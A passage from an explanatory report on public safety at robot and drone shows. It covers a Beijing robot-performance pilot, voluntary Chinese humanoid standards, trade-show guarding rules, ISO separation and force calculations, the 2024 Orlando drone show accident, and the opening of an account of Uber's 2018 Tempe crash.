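Most robot shows in China are outside the scheme. It applies only to companies under one district's jurisdiction, so it would not have covered the Xiangyang museum or its contractor. The Beijing News also describes the scheme's controls as applying to commercial, for-profit performances. Even a museum in Yizhuang might be exempt if it called its event a rehearsal, as the Xiangyang museum did, or didn't charge for it. The pilot covers only seven robots, while one rental platform used almost 1,000 in the first week of October.

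A reporter for Beijing Daily visited several malls and tourist sites that autumn. Some had fixed fences, some had only warning tape, and at others staff just told people to keep back. At a Beijing mall near the East Third Ring Road, customers paid 68 to 256 yuan to control a robot for 15 minutes. One customer who did not know the buttons made a robot dog leap forward, and the children pressed against the fence jumped back several steps. Nobody was hurt. A rule requiring a trained safety operator would change this business considerably, because customers operate the robots themselves.

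During the same holiday, humanoid robots paraded through a mall in Yizhuang, shaking hands and dancing. Whether or not they were part of the pilot, a fence set up for a fixed stage is poorly suited to robots that move through a crowd and are meant to touch people.

The pilot has produced no published safety results. On November 4, People's Daily quoted all three companies approvingly, and Akapani's representative said that the scheme made audiences safer. The article gives no count of shows, alerts, emergency stops or injuries, and names no company that had reached exit approval. Zone officials already plan to extend what works to factories, commercial services and public administration, but they will need a lot of data to know what works. Even if the robots gave 100 shows without an injury, a true rate of three injuries per 100 would still be statistically plausible.

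### Six national standards, all voluntary

National standards could cover robots that the permit does not. China's market regulator approved its first six national standards for humanoid robots under Announcement No. 43 of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). It made them public in October, and they take effect on April 1, 2027. Five set out technical requirements covering general principles, perception of surroundings, decision and planning, motion control, and manipulation of objects. The sixth specifies a platform for testing robots in simulation, so that different companies' results can be compared.

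None of the six standards is mandatory. The "/T" in the perception standard's number, GB/T 48317.2—2026, marks a recommended national standard in China. 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026) confirms that the motion control and manipulation standards are also recommended, and *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), from the trade site RFID世界网, describes all six that way. Ignoring a recommended standard does not in itself break the law. It can become binding if a regulation or contract refers to it, and the zone could write such a standard into its permit. A judge might also treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

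The wording inside the standards creates a second distinction. "Shall" marks what a robot has to meet before its maker can claim that it conforms, while "should" marks advice even for companies that adopt the standard. E Lei, whose center led the drafting of the motion-control part, discussed some of the figures in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026):

| Provision | Figure | Reported wording |
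|---|---|---|
| Speed when close to people | At most 0.5 meters per second | Recommended |
| Walking speed on flat ground, unloaded | At least 1 meter per second | Minimum |
| Updates on the robot's own posture and joints | At least 200 per second | Minimum |
| Calculation of whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds per cycle | Shall |
| Control of individual joints | At most 1 millisecond per cycle | Should |
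| One-armed grasp | 90% success with rigid objects, 85% with fragile ones | Minimum |
| Moving a heavy object | 15 kilograms or more | Should |

Most of these figures measure whether a robot can do useful work. E says they are minimum requirements and that a central aim is to make parts and interfaces compatible. The maximum speed near people is the only figure in the table that directly concerns bystanders. Beijing Daily calls it both a "red line" and a recommended maximum. The second description is more accurate because the standard is voluntary.

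The limit is about half an adult's strolling pace. At that speed a robot takes two seconds to cover a meter, which gives most adults time to step aside. But the newspaper explains the limit as a walking speed, and a robot that walks slowly can still kick fast. If a robot makes a full spin in one second with a 0.6-meter leg held straight out, its foot moves at about 3.8 meters per second, more than seven times the limit. The CCTV report *人形机器人如何动得稳干得好* (2026) mentions the broader principle that a robot's speed and power should both fall when it comes near a person. For a stage act, that would mean either slow choreography or enough distance that the robot is never near anyone.

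### Plans for a hundred more

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. Its draft plan, open for comment from August 25 to September 23, 2026, includes safety governance, ethical requirements, assessments of social impact and ways to grade robots' capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft is not binding, and the detailed operating requirements that Xinhua reports are for factories. The ministry issued five more standards on November 16, but those deal with evaluating intelligence, key components and training, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026).

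The draft's proposal for unique identifiers would help bystanders after an injury, though it would not prevent one. For a rented robot with an owner, an operator and a venue, a number linked to maintenance records would help an injured person find out whom to claim against. A separate standard on managing humanoids from factory to scrapyard already provides for one unchangeable number per robot. In Economic Information Daily's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026), Yu Xiuming of the China Electronics Standardization Institute connected that standard with collisions, loss of control and companies that blame one another after an accident.

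Fang Bin, a professor of AI at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Beijing Daily that robots could be graded by their relationship with people as well as by technical ability. Driving automation levels, by comparison, are based on how much the car does by itself. A robot's grade would depend on whether it touches people directly, whether it serves healthy people or those who are ill or disabled, and how capable it must be for the job. A robot that helps patients out of bed would face stricter requirements than one that carries boxes in an empty warehouse.

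For performances, the grade would have to depend on possible contact, because dancing robots aren't meant to touch their audience. If regulators considered only intended contact, a kicking routine would get a lower grade than a handshake. They would also need a category for children, who are neither ill nor disabled but are easily hurt and hard to keep behind a line. Families with children made up more than 80 percent of the audience at the rental platform's October shows.

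## Robots at trade shows and how far visitors must stand

Large trade shows already require some of the protections missing from Beijing's published conditions, including hard barriers and insurance. Organizers include these requirements in the contract a company accepts when it books a stand. The terms have to allow for operator mistakes as well as machine failures. Two well-known incidents in Guangdong province show why, although nobody has established whether an operator or a machine caused the second one.

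### A wrong button in Shenzhen

On November 17, 2016, the company Spreadview Century was showing a children's robot at the China Hi-Tech Fair in Shenzhen. At about 2 p.m. the robot, known as Xiaopang or Fabo, ran into a neighboring glass booth. Broken glass cut a visitor's ankles, and he went home after getting stitches at a hospital.

According to China Daily's *Robot attacks visitor during demonstration* (2016), the fair's organizing committee said that an employee had pressed "forward" instead of "reverse." In Sixth Tone's *Robot Goes Rogue at Shenzhen Fair, Injures Bystander* (2016), another employee said that his colleague had tried to pick up the 25-kilogram robot, found it too heavy and hit the wrong button by accident. The robot's automatic mode was off, so it could not avoid collisions by itself. The manufacturer, Beijing Evolver, also blamed the operator and said that it had compensated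 the injured man.

Operator error explains why the robot moved, but not why pressing one wrong button was enough to hurt someone. Neither report mentions a barrier, and the one automatic safeguard was off. Spreadview Century made projectors for the robot, not the robot itself, so its staff may not have known the machine well. Leng Xiaokun, who ran another robot company in Shenzhen, told Sixth Tone that manufacturers should spare no expense to prevent such accidents, even when an operator is at fault. Because the injury came from the glass rather than the robot, a safe distance based only on the robot's reach would have been too short.

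### A lunge in Taishan

In February 2025, several Unitree H1 humanoids appeared at a lantern festival in Taishan. One walked up to the crowd barrier and pitched forward, bringing its head close to an elderly woman, before security guards dragged it back. A video of the incident spread worldwide, often with the claim that the robot had attacked her.

Black Dot Research's *Does this video show an AI humanoid robot attacking and headbutting* (2025), a fact-check from Singapore, traced the clip to its original posts on the Chinese video app Douyin. Clearer footage from other angles showed no physical contact. A shelf jutting out from the bottom of the barriers could have caught the robot at the knees and tipped it over. Black Dot Research found no explanation from Unitree or the festival and rated the claim of an attack unproven.

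Asia Business Daily's later report, *When Reaching Out to the Robot, It Suddenly Snaps Its Head Forward*, puts the event in Tianjin, six days earlier than the fact-check does, and says that the manufacturer blamed "program settings or sensor errors." The fact-check is more reliable on the place because it matched the guards' uniforms with other footage from the Taishan festival. The cause is still unclear. Unitree may have commented after the fact-check came out, but a fall over the barrier also fits the footage.

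A deliberate attack is the least likely explanation. Two robotics researchers, Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska, pointed out on ScienceAlert that a user steers the H1 with a handheld joystick, and that such machines are far from being able to attack anyone intentionally. They still considered the danger to the public real. If the robot tripped, the barrier meant to protect the crowd helped cause the fall. Organizers therefore have to check the shape of a barrier's feet as well as its strength, and keep the robot far enough away that it never reaches the feet.

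### What exhibitors agree to

Three sets of rules show how differently trade show organizers approach protecting visitors from robots. *General Safety/Guarding of Equipment Motion & Hazards* is part of the 2026 exhibitor manual for Automate, a large American automation show. Deutsche Messe's *Technical Regulations* (2026) apply to every event on the Hannover exhibition grounds, including the industrial fair Hannover Messe. *Robotics* contains the terms for MWC Doha, a show run by GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade association.

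| | Automate | Deutsche Messe | GSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding | Solid panels, rails or fencing, usually at least 0.9 m high; no ropes or chains | Covers on the machine, or a closed-off danger area with warning signs | Fixed, strong barrier unless the robot is designed for human contact; no ropes |
| Risk assessment | Guarding rules do not ask for one | Exhibitor must base the guards on one | Exhibitor must submit one |
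| Checks | Organizer inspects displays | State labor inspectorate makes spot checks | Organizer approves in advance and inspects on site |
| Power to stop a display | Organizer can order the exhibitor to disable all movement | Organizer can prohibit operation at any time | Organizer can shut down a robot found outside its stand and may cut the stand's electricity |

Automate has the most detailed guarding rules. A robot without power may stand in the open. One that an exhibitor drives slowly by hand needs an ordinary barrier. A robot that runs automatically, or faster than 0.25 meters per second, needs someone supervising it the whole time and either a full enclosure at least 1.5 meters high or sensors that stop it completely before a person who enters the area can reach it.

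A separate rule covers robots that move among visitors. They must have no pinch points or sharp edges, and they must use sensors to detect people and avoid hazardous contact. A robot that doesn't meet these requirements must stay behind a barrier. If that rule had applied in Shenzhen, Fabo would have needed a barrier as soon as its staff switched off the automatic mode.

The full enclosure goes around the robot's "operating space," which Automate defines as the space the robot actually uses while performing its task. That definition suits an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid that wanders off its set path, as one did at the Chengdu mall, leaves its operating space at once, and the fence has to stop it. The rules require barriers to withstand people pushing or shoving, which is a reasonable start, but they set no test for a robot running into one. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and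 Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*, another AI-generated summary, describes humanoids crashing into barriers during preparations for two events in August 2026.

At MWC Doha, the safety requirements for a robot depend largely on how the exhibitor classifies it. A machine "designed for direct human interaction" needs a trained operator and approval from the organizer, GSMA, but no barrier. A dancing humanoid that also shakes hands could fall into this group, even though its kick is as dangerous as an industrial arm. GSMA normally asks for a certificate that the robot meets European rules, but it may accept a prototype without one if the exhibitor gives a safety justification, such as internal test results. The reviewer must then rely on the exhibitor's own evidence for the least proven machines, which makes the on-site inspection more important.

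Scheduling rehearsals before visitors arrive can also protect them. CES's *LVCC Exhibitors* (2026), a letter to companies at the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, set aside January 5, the day before the exhibits opened, for product testing and rehearsals. The Xiangyang museum did not keep its visitors and its rehearsal apart in this way.

### Who enforces the terms

These rules work like a permit, since the organizer sets conditions in advance and can stop the display. But the organizer is a private business, and the exhibitors are its customers. An accident could bring lawsuits and bad publicity, but the organizer also has a reason not to switch off a popular robot. None of the three documents includes information on how often organizers have shut down displays.

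The remedies are contractual too. At Automate, an exhibitor that breaks the rules must correct its display immediately at its own expense. GSMA may suspend an exhibitor's passes for repeated violations. Messe Frankfurt's *Technical Guidelines* (2026) bind exhibitors and let the organizer demand a hazard assessment or prohibit a machine. An injured visitor has not signed any of these contracts and usually cannot enforce them, but she could cite a broken rule as evidence of negligence. Insurance makes it more likely that someone can pay her, and in GSMA's *Exhibitor Health & Safety Declaration* companies confirm that they have suitable cover.

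At Hannover, state labor inspectors, who don't depend on the exhibitors' business, also check a sample of the machines on display. If Deutsche Messe has good reason for concern, it can bring in a qualified tester at the exhibitor's expense. A street festival or a mall has no such checks unless its manager writes similar terms and finds someone to enforce them.

Cutting power to the stand stops an industrial arm that is plugged in, but not a humanoid that runs on a battery. For a battery-powered robot, the organizer needs an operator who can stop it and enough space around it in case the operator reacts slowly.

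### Calculating the distance

ISO 13855, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, already gives engineers a method for deciding how much space is enough. In factories, they use it to decide where to put a sensor that stops a machine when somebody approaches. The sensor must be far enough away that the machine stops before the person reaches it. The calculation normally uses a walking speed of 1.6 meters per second.

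A robot that can move toward the person needs more room. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, covers this case in its 2025 edition with a method called speed and separation monitoring. The robot's control system tracks the gap between robot and person and slows or stops the robot before the gap becomes too small. The minimum gap is the sum of:

- the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes;
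- the distance the robot travels before it begins to brake;
- the distance it travels while braking;
- an allowance for reach;
- an allowance for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose a visitor walks at 1.6 meters per second toward a robot approaching at 1.0 meter per second. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows evenly to a stop over 0.7 seconds. It can extend a limb 1.0 meter from its body.

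The visitor keeps walking for the whole second and covers 1.6 meters. The robot covers 0.3 meters while it reacts. Because it brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so it covers another 0.35 meters (0.5 × 0.7). Adding 1.0 meter for the limb gives a total of 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.35 + 1.0 = 3.25 meters. If the sensors could misjudge each position by 0.1 meters, the gap would have to be 3.45 meters.

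The distance visitors must keep depends heavily on the robot's speed, because a faster robot travels further before it stops and takes longer to do so, which gives a visitor more time to approach. The table uses the same reaction time, reach and braking rate for every speed, and leaves out sensor error. The lowest speed is China's recommended maximum near people, and the highest is the top speed Asia Business Daily reports for the H1.

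| Robot's speed | Visitor's approach | Robot's travel | Reach | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.04 m | 0.24 m | 1.0 m | 2.28 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.60 m | 0.65 m | 1.0 m | 3.25 m |
| 3.3 m/s | 4.18 m | 4.80 m | 1.0 m | 9.98 m |

A real H1 may brake harder than assumed here, which would reduce the last figure. Even so, a show that lets a humanoid run needs far more space than one where it walks. For slow robots, most of the distance allows for the visitor's own movement, so the assumption that visitors walk steadily matters. A child running at 3 meters per second would raise the middle figure from 3.25 to 4.65 meters.

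Visitors can't walk through a solid barrier, so the distance calculation no longer has to include their approach. In the 1.0 meter per second example, the gap between robot and barrier then falls to 1.65 meters, plus allowances for sensor error and for visitors who lean over with an arm out. This makes barriers cheaper in a crowded hall, where floor space is expensive. They also protect visitors if the sensors fail.

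All of this assumes the robot detects the visitor and starts to brake. A robot that completes its dance routine whatever happens has no stopping time to put into the formula, so people have to stay beyond its full reach.

### Limiting the force of a collision

The other approach is to allow contact but make it gentle. Manufacturers build some industrial robots to work next to people, with low weight, rounded surfaces, limited speed and motors that stop when they meet resistance. Automate lets exhibitors show such robots without the usual fencing if they comply with ISO/TS 15066. ISO published this technical specification in 2016 and incorporated its content into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218.

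ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits on force and pressure for 29 points on the body. The limits come largely from a study in which researchers pressed a device against 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. A robot may press against a trapped person's abdomen with at most 110 newtons, roughly the weight of an 11-kilogram object. A brief knock that leaves the person free to move away may be twice as strong. The specification gives no acceptable value for a blow to the face or skull.

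These limits are meant for workplaces, where an employer chooses who works near the robot and can train them to know which way the arm will swing and to expect an occasional bump. Children have smaller bodies and react less predictably, and the adult measurements do not show how much force a child can take. The specification allows no blow to the face, but a five-year-old is only about 1.1 meters tall, so a limb that would brush an adult's hip can hit a child in the face, as happened in Xiangyang, where the kick landed on the girl's lip.

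The standards for distance have a similar gap. Deutsche Messe refers exhibitors to ISO 13857, which sets how far a guard must be from a moving part. It covers people aged 14 and over, and gives figures for younger children only for reaching through openings. Yet the Hannover regulations also apply to IdeenExpo, a science event for young people on the same grounds. According to GSMA's *Need help or information?*, MWC Barcelona admits no one under 16 except some nursing infants, so it mostly avoids the problem. Museums and malls can't exclude children, so they would need lower force limits based on evidence about children, or enough distance to rule out contact.

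### When stopping means falling

When someone presses the emergency stop on an ordinary industrial arm, the motors lose power and brakes hold the joints in place. A two-legged robot, however, stays upright only by constantly making small corrections with its motors. Zhu Haifeng of TÜV SÜD warned that it can fall over if it loses power in mid-step.

Engineers can instead program a controlled stop, in which the robot plants its feet or kneels before switching off. This is safer for anyone beside it, but it takes longer, and the distance calculation has to include the extra time. It also requires working motors and balance software, which may be what failed. An organizer should therefore assume the robot may fall in any direction.

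The H1 is 1.8 meters tall. In the example above, replacing the 1.0 meter of limb reach with this height raises the gap from 3.25 to 4.05 meters. A solid barrier would need 2.45 meters of empty space behind it, 0.65 for travel and 1.8 for the robot's height, and more if its arms were raised. In Taishan the crowd had no such space, because the robot came right up to the barrier. A higher barrier could make up for some of the missing distance, but one at Automate's 0.9-meter minimum reaches only halfway up an H1, and the robot's upper half could topple over it.

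Force limits do not help much with a fall either, because gravity pulls the robot down even after its motors have stopped. If a 1.8-meter robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 meters per second. A real robot bends at the joints and might land more softly, but the H1 weighs 47 kilograms and could badly hurt a small child underneath it.

### Standards for legged robots

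None of the ISO methods described here is binding at a typical robot show. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, excludes service robots where the public has access from its scope. Organizers can still use its distance formula, since the physics is the same in a mall.

Legged robots do not yet have their own ISO safety standard, even in factories. ISO's *New work item proposal* explained that existing standards for industrial robots did not address the risks of a machine that moves around, while the standard for driverless trucks excluded machines that have to balance. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* lists some hazards that fit neither category, including falls and the movements a robot makes to recover its balance. A robot that stumbles may throw out a leg or take several quick steps, which a visitor watching the planned routine cannot anticipate.

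ISO 25785-1 is supposed to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, which national experts review before a wider vote and publication. A second part, on installing such robots in a workplace, is to follow.

The finished standard will do little to protect spectators. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits its scope to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A humanoid that someone steers with a joystick at a lantern festival is outside the scope for both reasons. For robots in other settings, the draft refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482.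 Manufacturers could still model the design of stage robots on the finished standard's requirements, particularly any on how to stop without falling.

ISO has also completed a standard for testing how legged robots walk, ISO 18646-5, which is easy to mistake for a safety standard. It was approved on July 24, 2026. Chinese experts led its development, and a CCTV report calls it the first international standard for legged robots. The tests include stairs, slopes and obstacles. According to CCTV, they also cover perception, interaction and decision-making, for example when a robot has to find its way through a complicated area during an inspection or rescue.

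Buyers can use the test results from ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2026) to compare robots, but its scope statement says that the document is not intended for verifying safety requirements. Good scores have some bearing on safety, since a robot that keeps its footing on a slope is probably also less likely to fall off a stage. If an exhibitor offers such a result in place of a risk assessment, though, the organizer still has to ask how far the robot can reach, how long it takes to stop and where it will land if it falls.

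## The drone show accident in Orlando

On the evening of December 21, 2024, the company Sky Elements flew 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, in a free holiday light show at Lake Eola Park in Orlando, Florida. Shortly after takeoff, several drones collided and fell, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. The boy's family said he needed heart surgery, according to FOX 35's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*.

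Each drone followed a path that people had programmed in advance, so the show was automated but did not use AI. The accident is still a useful comparison because the show had official approval and an exclusion zone, which most of the Chinese robot shows lacked. ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida* reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, had permitted the show. The company's contract with the city required the drones to stay above the lake and clear of the crowd, according to WOGX's *Universal Orlando drones*.

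### Wrong settings before launch

The crew laid the drones out in a grid on a small peninsula in the lake. Show software uses a center point and a compass heading to place the performance on a map, then gives each drone a path from its spot on the ground to its place in the first picture. If either the center point or the heading is wrong, the whole performance will be out of position.

Both were wrong in Orlando. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the errors in its final report, which WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) summarizes. The source for the last error in the table is the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

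| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Show center about 5 m from the intended point | Software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths |
| Heading rotated by about 7 degrees | Show moved about 18 m closer to spectators |
| Corrected center reached only 498 of 500 drones | Two drones had different positions from the rest |
| Laptop kept an old geofence setting of 5 m instead of 1 m | Smaller safety area |
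| Crew did not send the file with the final flight paths | Drones took off without their final paths |

A seven-degree rotation moves a point 150 meters from the pivot by about 18 meters. The geofence, an electronic fence like the one in Beijing's pilot program, made the problem slightly worse. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had cut its standard buffer from 5 meters to 1 meter, but the drone pilot had not updated his laptop. The buffer is apparently how far a drone may stray outside its planned area before the fence reacts, so the old 5-meter setting left less room between the fence and the audience.

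The crew was also short of time. About five drones did not accept their launch data, and the crew worked on the Wi-Fi until all 500 appeared on the network, about five minutes before the show. They then rebooted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still had faults. Every remaining drone showed green, meaning ready to fly, but a drone with the wrong map could also show green.

Investigators gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to place the show's center over the actual launch site. They also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings. Mistyping a number is an ordinary mistake, and a company that flies hundreds of drones near families should expect it. Several mistakes got through because only the pilot was responsible for catching them.

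### Why the pilot let the show continue

The drones failed to rise in even layers at liftoff, the first visible sign of trouble. As they lit up and moved toward the first picture, they changed position and height and collided. Video shows one speeding toward the audience. About 48 drones, nearly a tenth of the fleet, came down, including five that investigators believe are in the lake.

The pilot watched the remaining drones by eye and on his control station. He told investigators that pausing the show and recovering the drones in midair would have taken several steps, and that given their flight paths it was safest to let them finish. The drones finished the show and landed without further trouble.

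His reasoning was not careless, since several hundred drones that stop together have to come down somewhere, and their routes home may cross. A humanoid robot poses a similar problem when an emergency stop makes it fall over. But the good outcome does not show that he was right, because he relied on a program that had just caused collisions, inside a fence that was too close to the crowd. He also had to work out the safest response while drones were falling. A company can decide this in advance by specifying which failures end a show and where the drones will land.

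A swarm may also move on before its pilot can react. In July 2023, a pilot in Melbourne launched 500 drones for a display over the harbor and saw, by eye and on his screen, that many were out of position. The drones flew to the show area anyway because that step was automatic, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*. The operator lost more than 400 of them. In *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), the bureau stressed the importance of effective checklists and of knowing everything the system can do. A pilot would have a real chance to abort if the swarm waited above the launch site until he confirmed the drones' positions.

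### The FAA waiver before and after the accident

American rules normally forbid one pilot to fly several drones at once and require anti-collision lights at night. A light show therefore needs a waiver, which permits departures from specified rules under set conditions. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2021) gave Sky Elements that permission until July 2025. By the time of the accident, a newer waiver with the same expiry date had apparently replaced it. A separate height permit signed that December, also titled *Certificate of Waiver*, refers to the newer waiver, which probably kept the main conditions.

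The 2021 conditions covered the right subjects. The company had to restrict and monitor the boundary of the operating area, verify that the geofence and the system for ending a flight worked, and post at least one observer for every 250 drones. The crew had to be able to halt operations if they became unsafe. But the FAA did not approve each site. It allowed flights at any location that met the criteria in the company's application, and the notice sent to the local FAA office 72 hours beforehand did not have to include a site plan. A misplaced geofence can also pass a functional test, because it still responds correctly when a drone reaches its boundary.

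The FAA suspended the waiver within days of the accident. FOX 35's *FAA announces suspension restricting drone company after holiday show mishap* reported that the suspension would last while the NTSB investigated. But the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), another height permit, refers to a new show waiver that Sky Elements had by early June 2025, more than a year before the final findings. By then the company had proposed more setup time, extra pilot training and a check by a chief pilot or second-in-command before each show.

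Its current permission, FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), runs from June 2026 to June 2028 and covers up to 1,000 drones. Several conditions address what went wrong at Lake Eola:

- A second certified pilot must agree to the final show plan, and both pilots must sign the checklist.
- Any change that could affect the flight or its boundaries requires a new evaluation and a new checklist.
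- If five drones behave abnormally, the pilot must hold the show and land them.
- The pilot must land the show immediately if three drones hit the outer fence, if one catches fire, or if two collide without triggering their normal automatic response.

The last condition would probably have required the Orlando pilot to end the show after the first collision. Landing the drones would still have carried the risks he described, but he would have known beforehand that he might have to do it.

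FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025) had set nearly these same conditions for a Cincinnati fireworks company in May 2025, so they are not a penalty designed for Sky Elements. One condition is looser than before, since Sky Elements now needs one observer for every 500 drones instead of every 250. The local office now receives a site plan with all the boundaries, but only before the first show of each season.

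The general ban on flying several drones at once was still in force in June 2026, so the FAA had tightened its requirements through individual waivers. A trade alliance backed by Sky Elements also released its own standards in January 2026, according to Dallas Innovates' *FAA waiver*.

None of this compensates the boy. If his family sues, federal law bars them from using the NTSB's finding of probable cause as evidence, although they can use the facts its investigators collected. They are still in a much better position than the family in Xiangyang, who could not get the robot's logs, because in Orlando a neutral agency examined memory cards from the fallen drones and published what it found.

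### How far a falling drone travels

The current waivers divide a show site into four zones. The innermost is the flight area, which must contain every planned path. A soft geofence surrounds it, and a drone that crosses it must return home or land. The third zone is a hard geofence, which shuts off the drone's motors. The outermost is a restricted area that spectators may not enter and that staff must watch. Shutting off the motors limits how far a drone can travel but makes it fall, so the restricted area must be wide enough for the drone to fall inside it.

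The Cincinnati company must calculate that width from the show's height, the drone's speed and the wind, and add a safety factor. Without air resistance, a drone would take about 4.5 seconds to fall 100 meters. If it was moving sideways at 10 meters per second when its motors stopped, it would land about 45 meters away. A tailwind of 5 meters per second could add up to 23 meters, for a total of about 68 meters.

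European drone law uses a simpler method. It protects "uninvolved persons," meaning people who are not taking part in the flight or who do not know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, a loudspeaker announcement or a line on a ticket does not make a festival audience "involved," because each person has to give permission and understand the risk. The families at Lake Eola were almost certainly uninvolved by that test. The FAA's waivers make such a test unnecessary by treating everyone as a non-participant except the crew and others needed for safety.

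The agency's rule of thumb is that a drone's horizontal distance from uninvolved people should be at least its height. A drone flying at 100 meters should therefore stay at least 100 meters away, which is 32 meters more than the horizontal distance covered in the windy fall described above. A light show in Europe generally needs its own authorization, but the same one-to-one ratio is a common starting point for the buffer on the ground.

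The rule protects people less near the ground. A drone falling from a height of 10 meters takes 1.4 seconds to land, and if it is moving sideways at 10 meters per second, it travels 14 meters in that time, which is more than its height. At that speed the rule is too weak below about 20 meters, even without wind. This matters for light shows because a swarm can go wrong just after takeoff, as it did in Orlando. European rules partly address this by setting a fixed minimum distance of 30 meters for some flights near people, though they reduce it to 5 meters for drones in a low-speed mode. Neither distance is enough if a drone keeps flying toward the crowd under power, so the geofence has to work as well.

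### Counting expected casualties

The height rule gives the same distance for ten spectators as for ten thousand. American rules for rocket launches take the number of people into account. They limit the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to 0.0001 per launch, or an average of one person per 10,000 launches.

To find the expected number, the operator estimates each person's chance of becoming a casualty and adds up the chances. People in similar positions can be grouped, so the sum is the number in each group multiplied by the chance for each member. The figures below are invented:

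| Group | People | Chance for each person | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing area | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00003 |
| Nearby town | 20,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.00002 |
| Boats under the flight path | 40 | 1 in 1 million | 0.00004 |
| Total | 23,040 | | 0.00009 |

The total is just under the limit of 0.0001. The 40 people already in boats account for almost half of it, and another 20 would raise it to 0.00011. The operator would then have to clear some of the boats, change the flight path or wait. A separate limit of 1 in 1 million on the risk to any individual stops an operator from putting a few people in great danger just because the total is low. This partly answers Hansson's objection to adding up harms without asking who bears them.

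The same arithmetic could apply to drone shows. Suppose a stray drone reaches the audience at one show in 1,000 and seriously injures someone in a tenth of those cases. The expected number of serious injuries is then 0.0001 per show, which equals the rocket limit. But a company that put on 1,000 shows a year would seriously injure a spectator about once a decade, so a limit per event can be too weak for events held every night. The quarterly figures on shows, collisions and injuries that the FAA now requires could replace these guesses. Estimating how often a tired crew enters the wrong heading would still be hard.

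### Checking the zone on site

Both methods assume that the drones are in their planned positions. An 18-meter shift would cut a 100-meter buffer to 82 meters, still more than the 68 meters in the example of a windy fall. But if a crew had calculated the fall precisely and allowed 75 meters, the same shift would leave 57, and a falling drone could reach the front row. A company that calculates its zone more exactly therefore has to check the drones' position more carefully.

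A second signature is a weak check if both pilots read the same wrong number from the same laptop. It would be better to check the software against the site. A crew member could carry a drone to a corner of the launch grid and then to the spectator barrier, while the second pilot confirms that the map shows it in the right place each time. This would take a few minutes and probably have revealed an 18-meter error. The crew should repeat the check after any change to the center or heading, and should not launch if there is no time to do so.

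Even with a correctly placed zone, someone must be ready to end the show, because a drone under power can cross a buffer designed for a falling one. That person needs the authority to abort, a landing plan the crew has rehearsed, and enough time to act between liftoff and the first picture.

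## The pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Tempe

Each of Uber's test cars in Arizona carried a safety driver to take over if the software failed. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until about a second before the collision.

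The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was on its second lap of a fixed test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was traveling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The road was dry and had working streetlights. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

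### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
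| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software recognizes an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but it discarded that history whenever the object's classification changed. It therefore treated one woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her movement alone only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

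Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company used motorized dummies on a closed course to train its drivers for jaywalkers, but it had not designed its software to handle them. A closed-course test with someone pushing a bicycle across the road might have exposed the problem without endangering anyone.

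### Enough room to stop

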